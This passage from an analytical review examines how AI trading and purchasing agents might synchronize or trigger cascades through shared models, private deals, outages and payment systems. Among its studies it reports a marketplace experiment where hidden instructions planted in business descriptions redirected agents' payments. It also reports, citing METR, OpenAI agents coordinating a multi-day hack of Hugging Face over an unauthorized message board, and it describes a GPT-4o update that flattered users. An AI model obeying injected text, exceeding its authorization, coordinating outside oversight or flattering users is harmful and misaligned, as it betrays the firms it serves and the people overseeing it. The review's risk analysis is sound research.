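The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them form 21 pairs, only three of which match models from the same company, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The test also compared different models with each other, so it provides no evidence about copies of one model.

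The researchers averaged five answers per scenario before computing the correlations between models. Averaging removes much of the randomness in single answers, so two agents that each decide once would probably agree less. All the models also read the same price trends and analysts' views, so some of their agreement is a response to common news. More capable models may simply read that news more consistently.

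Hansen and Lee found an error that only one model made. Their signals were normally white for good news and blue for bad. When they changed the colours to red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad, although the instructions explained the colours. Llama 3 also made poor decisions, sometimes following the crowd. Claude 3.7 performed about as well as before, as did Nova Pro for the most part.

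If all the traders in a market had used Claude 3.5, good news would have lowered the price. With a mixture of models, other traders would have opposed some of the mistaken trades. This is a reason to use several models, even if capable models agree on most things. The two Claude models behaved very differently although they came from the same company, so measuring diversity by the number of companies can also overstate how alike the models are.

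Giving agents different personalities had much less effect. Hansen and Lee told some agents to act as professional traders, others as automated advisers, and others as typical people driven partly by greed and fear. The agents made very similar decisions, and the models' explanations did not reflect the assigned roles. Two firms that describe their agents differently may therefore still get nearly the same behaviour if they share a base model. Different stock levels and deadlines would probably make their agents behave more differently, because they change which purchase is best.

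### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

Kohli examines a different source of synchronization, agents' automatic rules for when to sell. The agents in his unreviewed simulation are simple programs, not language models. They manage clients' money in 20 American shares, and their orders move the prices. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%.

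Kohli's main measure is how far the agents push down the whole market over five days, taken at the level that only 1% of periods exceed. This fall was about 1.4% when agents held 5% of the market. Replacing one dominant model provider with ten equal ones barely changed it. Giving agents different settings for their selling rules cut it by about half, and spreading each sale over five days cut it by about a quarter.

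This is compatible with *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, in which shared beliefs caused the damage, because the two markets differ. That study's market has a single asset, so any shared pessimism leads everyone to sell it. Kohli's agents choose among 20 shares, so their shared opinions mostly move money from one share to another and leave total demand for shares about the same.

Kohli also tested the effect of giving agents bad information that made them pessimistic about all the shares. When it reached every provider's agents, as common news would, the market fell by about 1.2%, whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones. When it reached only one provider's agents, as a fault in one model would, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider had 80% of the agents and by 0.19% if it had 10%. The two studies agree that a false belief about the whole market does harm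 if enough agents hold it.

The carton trade resembles both markets. If buyers' agents all predict a carton shortage, they all try to buy more cartons, as in the market with one asset. If they all favor the same packaging firm, they concentrate their orders there while its rivals have spare capacity. Using different models would help spread the orders if the models favor different suppliers, but it would do less to prevent a rush for cartons if the forecasts all rely on the same news.

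The selling rules most clearly support the damping argument in these simulations. The agents calculate volatility and losses from public prices, so without those prices the rules would have little to react to, and most of the selling they cause should disappear. But the price would matter mainly as a common input, since Kohli's estimates of the loop gain stayed low.

Kohli also compared agents that check risk every day with a traditional automated adviser that holds the same opinions about shares but reviews each client once a month, on staggered dates. When they managed a twentieth of the market, the agents caused a fall about 1.8 times as large, although the margin of error runs from almost no difference to about 2.6 times. The two systems also differed in trading speed and in how they responded to large price moves. Even so, the comparison suggests that staggered decisions can dampen a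 fall even when there is a public price. Agents that buy cartons when their own firm's supply runs low might get much of the same benefit.

The two studies are not fully independent. Kohli based the level of agreement between different providers' models on the estimate in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, so any error in that estimate carries over. His programs also can't depart from their selling rules, whereas a language model could override such a rule or invent a similar one without being told to.

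### Which channels each study switched on

In all these studies, the agents saw a common price. The table lists what else they shared and whether their orders could move the price.

| Study | Common price | Orders move the price | Common news | Common model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee, moving price | Yes | Yes | Public record of trades | Yes, one per run |
| Hansen and Lee, frozen price | Yes, fixed at 50 | No | Public record of trades | Yes, one per run |
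| Henning and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None beyond the instructions | Yes, or six models mixed |
| Song | Yes | Probably not (backtest) | Varied from none to full | Not varied |
| *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, scenarios | Yes, within each scenario | No | Analysts' views | No, seven models |
| *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, market | Yes | Yes | Neutral or false comments | Yes, one per run |
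| Kohli | Yes | Yes | Bad information in some runs | Varied by provider |

None of these simulations removes the shared price while keeping everything else the same. Song's shows that news can synchronize agents that already share a price, but not how synchronized they would be if each saw different prices. Kohli's measures the harm from the selling rules when every agent sees the same price fall. It doesn't test how much of that harm would remain if each agent saw only its own deals.

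Hansen and Lee's frozen-price simulation comes closest to removing the shared public price. The agents' trades can't change the price, but the price and the record of trades are still public. In the carton trade, both would be private. The result is still useful because it shows that feedback can continue through the record when trades no longer move the price.

Researchers could adapt the market with false comments to test the damping argument directly. The agents would use the same model and read the same comments, but they would trade in pairs and learn only the prices of their own deals. Researchers could then check whether pricing errors were smaller or larger than in the public market, and whether one agent's error still changed what others paid several deals later. If they ran each market twice, once with shared comments and once with different comments for each agent, they could separate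 the errors caused by shared news from those caused by a shared price.

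## Experiments in which agents deal in pairs without a shared price

The experiments closest to such a market leave out goods and money. They test whether agents that meet only in pairs, and never see what the rest are doing, end up behaving alike. If they do, a population can converge without a shared price or any other public signal.

### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language-model agents play the naming game, an established model of how conventions form. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without knowing what the other will choose. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent then learns its partner's choice. Its prompt contains only its own last five meetings and doesn't mention a wider population.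 Agents earn nothing for agreement beyond the pair.

Most populations consisted of 24 copies of one model choosing among ten letters. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all now outdated. At first most meetings failed. Then one letter became more common than the others, and soon every agent was using it. This took about 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2, which was slower. Populations of 200 needed about as many rounds, although each round included more meetings.

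Agents can align completely through private contact. Each agent remembers its partners' choices, and those memories influence how it acts in later meetings, which in turn affects other agents. This is reflexive feedback without any public information. The loop gain was probably above 1, since a choice with a small early lead quickly spread to the whole population.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then looked at single decisions by Llama 3.1, using only two names, Q and M. An agent kept its name 99.4% of the time after a successful first meeting and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one. Two agents that fail to match therefore usually swap names, which leaves the number using each name unchanged. A bias toward M appeared at the third decision. An agent that had first played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the reverse history chose Q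 only 45% of the time. M's share rose from almost half of first choices to 56% of third choices, and it kept growing in later meetings.

The researchers call the result collective bias, meaning that a population favours one outcome more than one would expect from its members' own first choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference among the ten letters when they had no memory of earlier meetings, but their populations still settled on some letters much more often than on others.

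The researchers tested how easily a settled convention could be overturned by planting agents that always used the other name. Converting everyone else took planted agents making up between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which name was in use. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any planted agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. If contract terms spread in a similar way, one packaging firm whose agent always insists on payment in advance might change the terms of a whole market or have no lasting effect, and it would be hard to predict which.

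### Larger groups

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), found that larger populations amplified such quirks. Agents again met in random pairs and remembered five meetings, but chose between two words. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then had simulated agents draw their choices from those probabilities. Runs with the actual language models gave closely matching results.

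The four models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. The researchers wanted word pairs likely to show bias, so many of the pairs carry social meaning. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but the Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and the GPT and Llama populations on "his".

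The outcome was more certain in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the favoured word won in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. The group size at which one outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, the favoured word switched only in groups of six or more, so testing a single agent or a pair would have predicted the wrong word. But for two of the eleven word pairs, large Llama populations often failed to agree.

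Either word can win by chance in a small group, but in a large group the luck averages out, as independent errors do across many private deals. A slight bias in how the model responds to its history then determines which word wins.

Each run also used a separate population that had no contact with the others, but once the populations were large enough, they all ended up with the same word. Two carton markets on different continents might therefore adopt the same habit without exchanging any messages, if their agents used the same base model.

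### When everyone sees the count

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave agents a similar choice but made their choices public. Each agent held one of two meaningless options. On its turn, it saw a list of what every other agent currently supported and chose again. It had no memory and earned no reward. The list is a public signal that the agents' own choices change, so the experiment is a useful comparison for private dealing but not an example of it.

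Let m be the lead of one option, as a share of the group. If 60 of 100 agents support it and 40 don't, m is 0.2. For nearly all the models, the probability that the next agent chose that option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 2, the next agent joins the 60 with probability 0.69, so the lead tends to grow. At β = 0.5 the probability is only 0.55, and the lead tends to shrink. For small leads, the formula makes the expected lead among new choices about β times the current one. The majority force is therefore a loop gain, and as usual the dividing line is 1.

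A group with β slightly above 1 hovers around a partial majority. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that full agreement requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew. Consensus broke down at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

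Researchers disagree about why larger groups failed. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeats the measurement and attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognized a strong majority in a list of any length, but they missed a weak one in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues instead link the decline to the social setting, because list length hardly affected how well the models did at simple counting. Both could be right if a model counts carefully only when asked to. If perception is the limit, a marketplace could accidentally remove it by displaying a count such as "620 of 1,000 buyers chose this supplier".

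In the naming game, an agent reads five meetings regardless of the population's size, so this limit doesn't arise. Replacing a public list with private contact could therefore make agreement easier in a large group. But the naming game also rewards matching and gives agents a memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of private contact.

Agreement may also be hard to undo. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that his more recent work found tipping points with hysteresis, meaning that restoring the original conditions does not restore the original behaviour.

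### Buying through private messages

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft that looks more like the carton trade. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for a meal or a contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A search returned names and descriptions. To learn the price and other details, the customer's agent had to write to a business, which could reply with a proposal. Customers' agents did not see the proposals others received, but they were given the average price of what they wanted, a benchmark the biscuit maker's agent lacked.

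Agents chose the first proposal to arrive 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the setting. The rate was lowest for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it accepted 60% of first proposals and 13% of third ones. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some settings. A business's position in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices, so those choices depended on how quickly the business replied.

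One of the better arguments for private bargaining is that an agent holding several offers can catch an error, as in Lock and colleagues' trading networks. This argument is weaker when an agent accepts the first quote, because it has no other offer to compare it with.

If all buyers reward the fastest reply, their orders could also concentrate on a few suppliers, which would become hubs even though no buyer knows what the others are doing. Every model tested had this bias, so using models from different AI companies would not prevent it. But because the market was static and Bansal and colleagues did not let agents learn from earlier rounds, the experiment can't show whether the consequences of this shared bias would in turn affect the buyers.

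When searches returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses.

Prices in this market were private, but descriptions were public. The researchers planted manipulative text in some descriptions, including invented awards, hidden instructions to the reader, and false claims that rival restaurants were under investigation. When the buyers were GPT-4o or one of two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected all payments to the manipulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected. Any agent that searches the directory may read the same false claim, so a directory can influence many otherwise private deals in the same way.

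### Demand that moves with the model

The effect of a common model is easiest to see when agents have no contact. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a mock web page with eight products and asked them to pick one. Prices were posted and did not change with purchases. The agents did not interact or see each other's choices, so if they chose alike, the cause had to be the page or the model.

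Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands sold nothing. The researchers shuffled the products between trials so they could measure the effect of position separately from that of the product. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position still mattered when agents got a plain data list instead of a page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

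When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, demand shifted substantially between products, and the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. In a real market, a supplier could lose a large share of its orders overnight because an AI company had updated a model, with no news to explain the change. Dealing in private would not reduce the loss.

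Allouah and colleagues also tested the first step of a possible feedback loop. They gave a seller's agent data on competitors' sales and let it rewrite a product description to appeal to AI buyers. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the tests. If rivals responded by rewriting their descriptions, demand would keep shifting, but the experiment stopped after the first rewrite.

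### Sellers who undercut one another

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), agents did face the consequences of their earlier decisions. Five sellers, all running the same model, offered the same product for 365 simulated days. Each day they set a price and bought stock at a cost of 1 per unit. They also paid a fixed overhead, and a seller that ran out of money left the market permanently. The customers were simple programs that compared a few sellers and bought from the cheapest. Sellers could see a random sample of their rivals' prices from the day before, so prices were posted, but there was no single market price.

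When customers compared three sellers each, 87% of Gemini 3 Flash sellers and 67% of GPT 5.4 sellers went bankrupt. They cut prices in response to each other until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged more than three times cost. No Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers went bankrupt. These percentages come from three runs, or 15 sellers per model, so the difference between 87% and 67% could easily be chance, though the difference between either figure and zero probably isn't. The same market was stable or ruinous depending on how strongly the model reacted to a rival's price, which corresponds to g in the linear model.

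Karten and colleagues compare the collapse to the 2010 flash crash. A year-long price war among five firms is much slower, but it has the same kind of feedback loop, in which each price cut gives firms a reason to make another.

The collapse got worse when customers compared more sellers. When they compared all five, at least 65% of sellers went bankrupt with every model, even if every seller was told never to sell below cost. Either the agents ignored the instruction or something else, such as unsold stock, also bankrupted them. When each customer saw only one seller, giving three of the five sellers this instruction was enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or less.

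Collapses were rarer when prices were less visible, but this is weaker support for the damping argument than it appears, because the experiment varied how many sellers each customer compared. The paper's introduction instead attributes the effect to sellers seeing more of their rivals' prices. A customer who sees one seller can't reward a price cut by switching, whereas one who sees all five always buys from the cheapest, so the experiment changed the payoff from undercutting. Showing customers fewer sellers weakens the coupling between sellers by weakening competition, and buyers who can't compare prices may pay more.

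Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to keep its prices steady. When some sellers used it, 68% of their untrained competitors survived, compared with none before the training. A few agents that don't follow price cuts can apparently protect the others.

### Contact or a common model

The table lists the features of each study that help to separate alignment through contact from alignment through a common model.

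| Study | What an agent saw of the others | Models within one population | What the researchers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | One partner at a time, last five meetings | One | Partners, order of names |
| Flint and colleagues | One partner at a time, last five meetings | One | Partners, order of words |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Everyone's current choice | One | Names of the two options |
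| Allouah and colleagues | Nothing | No population, three models compared | Positions on the page |
| Karten and colleagues | A sample of rivals' posted prices | One, some with special instructions or training | Which sellers each customer saw |

In the naming game, agents reach agreement through contact, but the name they agree on depends mostly on the model. Groups of people, who don't share a base model, have also reached consensus in laboratory versions. In the mathematical version, agents with no preferences reach consensus too, but on a name that varies at random from run to run. Populations of language models instead keep favouring the same names. When the list included the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly picked "A" in their first meeting, so little disagreement remained for later meetings to resolve.

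Collective bias falls somewhere in between. It comes from the model's lopsided responses to certain histories, which every agent in the population shares, but it appears only after agents have met. A test on single agents misses it unless the test includes those histories. None of the three studies of names and opinions mixed different models, which would be the obvious way to test how much the bias depends on identical agents. Flint and colleagues name this as a next step.

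Random pairing also keeps groups of agents from settling into local habits, because every agent soon meets others from outside its group. Firms tend to return to the same suppliers, so local habits could last longer in a real market. The naming experiments therefore probably overstate how easily the carton trade would align, although a large wholesaler or marketplace could do some of the mixing that the random pairing did.

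### Names and cancelled orders

Agreement on a name is fairly weak evidence about the kind of cascade that would worry a regulator. In the naming game, an agent scores only by matching its partner, and every name is as good as any other. That corresponds to r = 1 in Morris and Shin's model, whereas a biscuit maker's r is usually close to zero. There is also no penalty for changing a name, while a buyer that cancels an order may be left without cartons. Agents needed at least a dozen meetings each to agree on a name, and a firm that negotiates once a month would need a year or more to have that many.

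Once every agent says M, the process ends and nobody is worse off. A cancelled order, by contrast, takes cash from a packaging firm, which may then cancel its own order with a paper mill. The mill loses the money whether or not its agent has changed its mind. Withdrawn credit drains a borrower's cash in the same way, as in the bank runs. Because these cascades pass through cash and contracts, a study of beliefs or words can't measure their loop gain. Measuring it would require knowing how many further cancellations a single cancellation causes.

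The naming game is better evidence about the terms of trade, because agents often do benefit from using the same terms as others. They might converge on a standard delivery window, a default penalty or a habit of asking for payment in advance. Each of these could be harmless by itself, but if every packaging firm asked for advance payment, all of them would be exposed to a run like the one among the 200 buyers. Private contact would already have spread the weakness, and a common input would then be enough to set off the run.

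To study such a cascade, researchers could give each agent cash, stock and contracts, make one firm fail, and count the cancellations at every step. Failures would be public in some runs and private in others. Among the existing experiments, firms could go bankrupt only in Agent Bazaar's price war, where sellers could see some of their rivals' prices.

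## Observations of deployed agents and the services they share

Few deployed agents yet have the authority to cancel an order or withdraw credit. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, reported in her speech *Agents of change* that shoppers and merchants still mainly use agents for recommendations, while people complete the purchases. Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) also describes adoption as early and limited. The note appeared in an International Monetary Fund series but expresses Davidovic and Tourpe's own views.

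Companies are building the missing step. Davidovic and Tourpe list a checkout inside ChatGPT, an Amazon assistant that can buy from other companies' websites, and schemes from Visa and Mastercard for telling legitimate agents from malicious ones. These mostly support consumer purchases, not negotiations like the one over cartons. Deployed systems therefore provide more evidence about what agents have in common than about how they react to one another.

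### Market share and acting alike

One provider accounts for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide, according to a September 2026 figure that Kohli cites from StatCounter, a web analytics company. StatCounter counts visits to websites in its network that start with a click in a chatbot. It misses conversations that don't lead to a click and agents that firms run through a provider's programming interface.

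Firms spread their money more widely. Menlo Ventures estimated in 2025, partly from a survey of about 500 American managers, that three providers received 88% of what firms spent on models. Menlo invests in Anthropic, one of the three, so it has an interest in the ranking.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (H), the sum of squared market shares, puts both figures on one scale. H is 0.66 for consumers, which is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same provider, and about 0.28 for firms' spending.

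Two agents with the same provider may still act differently. In Kohli's model, the average correlation between two agents' views is

(1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H],

where c measures how much different providers' models agree, and h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from their own clients' circumstances. Kohli's effective numbers of 2.0 and 3.5 rest on c = 0.48 and h = 0.4. The table adds a case in which clients' circumstances matter much more.

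| Provider mix | H | Correlation at h = 0.4 | Effective number of agents | Correlation at h = 0.9 | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 12 |
| Firms | 0.28 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 0.06 | 16 |
| Many equal providers | 0 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 21 |

Changing h matters far more here than changing the provider mix. For agents that buy cartons, h may be closer to 0.9 than to 0.4 because stock levels and deadlines differ between firms, but this is a guess. Without measurements of c and h for purchasing agents, no one can infer from market shares how alike those agents are. One provider also offers several models, and firms on the same model may use different versions.

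Kohli's simulations gave a similar result. Across 240 simulated economies, provider concentration did not help forecast market-wide selling, with an R² of −0.01 (slightly worse than always guessing the average). The correlation between agents' views had an R² of 0.12, and an index that used the agents' combined trades, public returns and an estimate of price impact reached 0.56. Market share is more useful for estimating how many agents a single fault can affect.

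### Outages

On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing capacity to other firms, interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Shops, banks, apps and the AI search company Perplexity stopped working around the world. They failed together because they depended on the same data centres, not because they reacted to each other, so this part of the outage was synchronization through a common input.

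Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but much of the disruption lasted into the afternoon because a feedback loop had started inside its systems. Many servers had lost contact with the software that manages them. So many tried to reconnect that their attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. The same kind of loop could start on a slow marketplace whose agents keep resending requests.

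The outage doesn't show that purchasing agents would have reacted to one another. But if one provider failed, firms might all switch to the same backup and overload it. Agents that had missed a day's orders might also place them all in the hour after service returned, and a supplier could mistake the rush for a surge in demand.

Using two model providers doesn't protect against the failure of a service they both depend on. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude.

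Breeden expects more disruption of this kind. AI tools are finding many security flaws, which firms must fix quickly, before attackers exploit them. But a fix can itself do damage, as the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. She wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than before. A faulty update is a common input, and it starts a cascade only if the firms that stop working disrupt others.

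### An update and its withdrawal

Unlike an outage, a bad model update does not stop agents from working, and their owners may not notice the change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The change reached a huge number of users at about the same time, without any contact between their conversations, so it was synchronization. There was also a slower feedback loop, in which the model's answers influenced users' ratings and those ratings influenced the next version of the model. OpenAI later explained that the update had made more use of ratings from users, who had sometimes rewarded agreeable answers. Complaints about the new version led OpenAI to withdraw it, which formed a corrective loop.

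The correction was quick because one company was in control, much as a single platform allowed a single halt in 2010. But OpenAI acted because people read the flattering answers and compared them in public. If an update led carton-buying agents to concede 2 cents too much, each firm would see only its own deals and might blame its supplier. Allouah and colleagues detected the shift in demand only because they had run the same test before and after Google updated Gemini.

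The effect on prices would also depend on who used the updated model. If the buyers' and sellers' agents both became more accommodating, their concessions might partly cancel out, but if only the buyers' agents did, all the buyers would overpay at the same time. Firms that use a model through an API can often stay on an earlier version for a while, which would spread the change over weeks.

### Messages between agents

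In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents responded to one another's messages, so this involved feedback as well as synchronization. It is the clearest real case here of agents influencing one another without a price, but these agents were not trading for separate firms.

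Commercial agents are getting authorized channels too. Davidovic and Tourpe describe standards that let agents from different vendors exchange plans, negotiate and delegate tasks. If a packaging firm's agent used such a channel to warn of a paper shortage and then reported the early orders that followed, its messages could create the same loop as the newspaper's reports of a rush for cartons.

### Payments that wait for one another

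The most worrying example from official work on payments doesn't require a price either. In a real-time gross settlement system, banks pay each other one payment at a time and in full. A bank needs enough cash on hand for each payment, but holding idle cash is costly, so each bank has a reason to wait for others to pay and use that money for its own payments. In the standard model of this choice, banks can end up all paying early or all paying late.

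*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), examined how ChatGPT might manage cash in these systems. According to Davidovic and Tourpe's summary, the model did so competently without special training. It kept some cash in reserve, put urgent payments first and weighed delays against the cost of cash. A brief from SUERF, a European forum for central bankers and economists, describes an agent that chose to start with modest funds when money was expected later in the day, and to rely on incoming payments for the rest.

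Waiting for incoming money before paying is sensible for one bank, but it can fail if every bank does it. Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million, B owes C the same amount, and C owes A the same amount. If one bank starts with $100 million, that money can go round the circle and settle all three debts. If all three start with $20 million and wait for the rest, nobody can pay.

The three banks are synchronized because their agents made the same choice. Feedback begins when a late payment makes the bank expecting it pay late too. If each bank in a long chain holds back 80 cents for every dollar that fails to arrive, an initial delay of $100 million grows to about $500 million in total. This can happen even if each bank sees only its own account.

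It is unclear whether many copies of a model would cause such gridlock. The agent in the SUERF brief made somewhat different choices from run to run as the scenarios became more complicated, which could keep copies from all waiting at once. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that similar models with similar goals could synchronize payments, increase the cash that banks need during the day and strain settlement. They argue partly by analogy with trading algorithms and do not report a case of this happening.

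PYMNTS, a trade publication, describes a similar danger, also hypothetical, in company treasuries, where thousands of agents might delay payments to save cash. This resembles the carton trade, where late payments could spread from firm to firm as cancelled orders could.

### Official plans for stopping agents

Breeden concludes that trading agents could amplify volatility when markets are under stress if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. The Bank of England is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to learn which features of agents' design lead to herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank cited its testing when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

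Breeden also raises the possibility of market-wide limits or "kill switches" for faulty AI models. These would be harder to design for payments than for an exchange, because agents may work across several platforms with no single operator. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed switch could become a single point of failure, or that attackers could trigger it. They prefer controls at several levels that slow agents down before stopping them.

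The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has focused on what each institution should do. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), recommends 12 practices, including managing the risk of relying on a few suppliers. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB asks firms in its final guidance to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval.

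Such triggers should catch many errors at individual firms. But if many firms choose similar triggers, the same shock could leave all their agents waiting for approval at once. Something like this happened in 2010, when automatic pauses at many trading firms left few buyers for shares. Davidovic and Tourpe note that waiting for human approval can make a shortage of cash worse. Firms could reduce this risk by using different thresholds and letting urgent payments through while staff review the rest.

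Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, proposes dividing markets into segments so that a human-run part remains available if the AI-run part fails. His paper is openly speculative. He considers circuit breakers and kill switches partly an illusion in a scenario where people can't understand how AI agents make decisions. Segmentation could keep a failure from spreading, but agents running on the same model could still make the same mistake in every segment that used them.

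### How a cascade would show up

None of these official assessments confirms a cascade in bilateral agent commerce. Breeden discusses herding among agents as a possibility, as do Davidovic and Tourpe. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no cascade has happened, because few agents can yet complete deals on their own and outsiders don't see the terms of private ones. A small cascade could also be mistaken for an ordinary shortage or a run of late payments.

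The order in which firms are affected could help distinguish a cascade from a common input. After a bad model update, firms that use the model should change their behaviour at about the same time, whether or not they trade with each other. In a cascade, trouble should spread from one firm to its trading partners and then to their partners, including firms that use other models or no AI.

To estimate the loop gain for cancellations, researchers would need the time of every order, cancellation and late payment, the firms on both sides, and the model version each agent used. They would also need to know what news or marketplace data the agents had read.

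An outage at one provider would be a natural experiment. Researchers could follow firms whose own agents kept working but whose suppliers' agents had stopped, and compare them with similar firms whose suppliers were unaffected. If the first group began cancelling orders or paying late, the trouble had probably spread through their dealings with those suppliers, since their own agents were still working.

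Some of the records may soon exist. Davidovic and Tourpe describe a payment standard that attaches a signed permission to an agent's actions, identifying the agent and what it may spend. Records of these permissions could show which agent paid whom, but they would probably miss rejected offers and orders cancelled before payment. Marketplaces may hold records of those, and a firm's logs could show why its agent acted.

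Confidentiality is less of an obstacle to measuring synchronization. Kohli shows that platforms could combine their figures so that a regulator sees only totals, with a little random noise added to protect individual clients. The regulator could then see whether thousands of agents had delayed payments on the same morning. To tell whether the delays had spread from firm to firm, it would also need to know which firms deal with each other.
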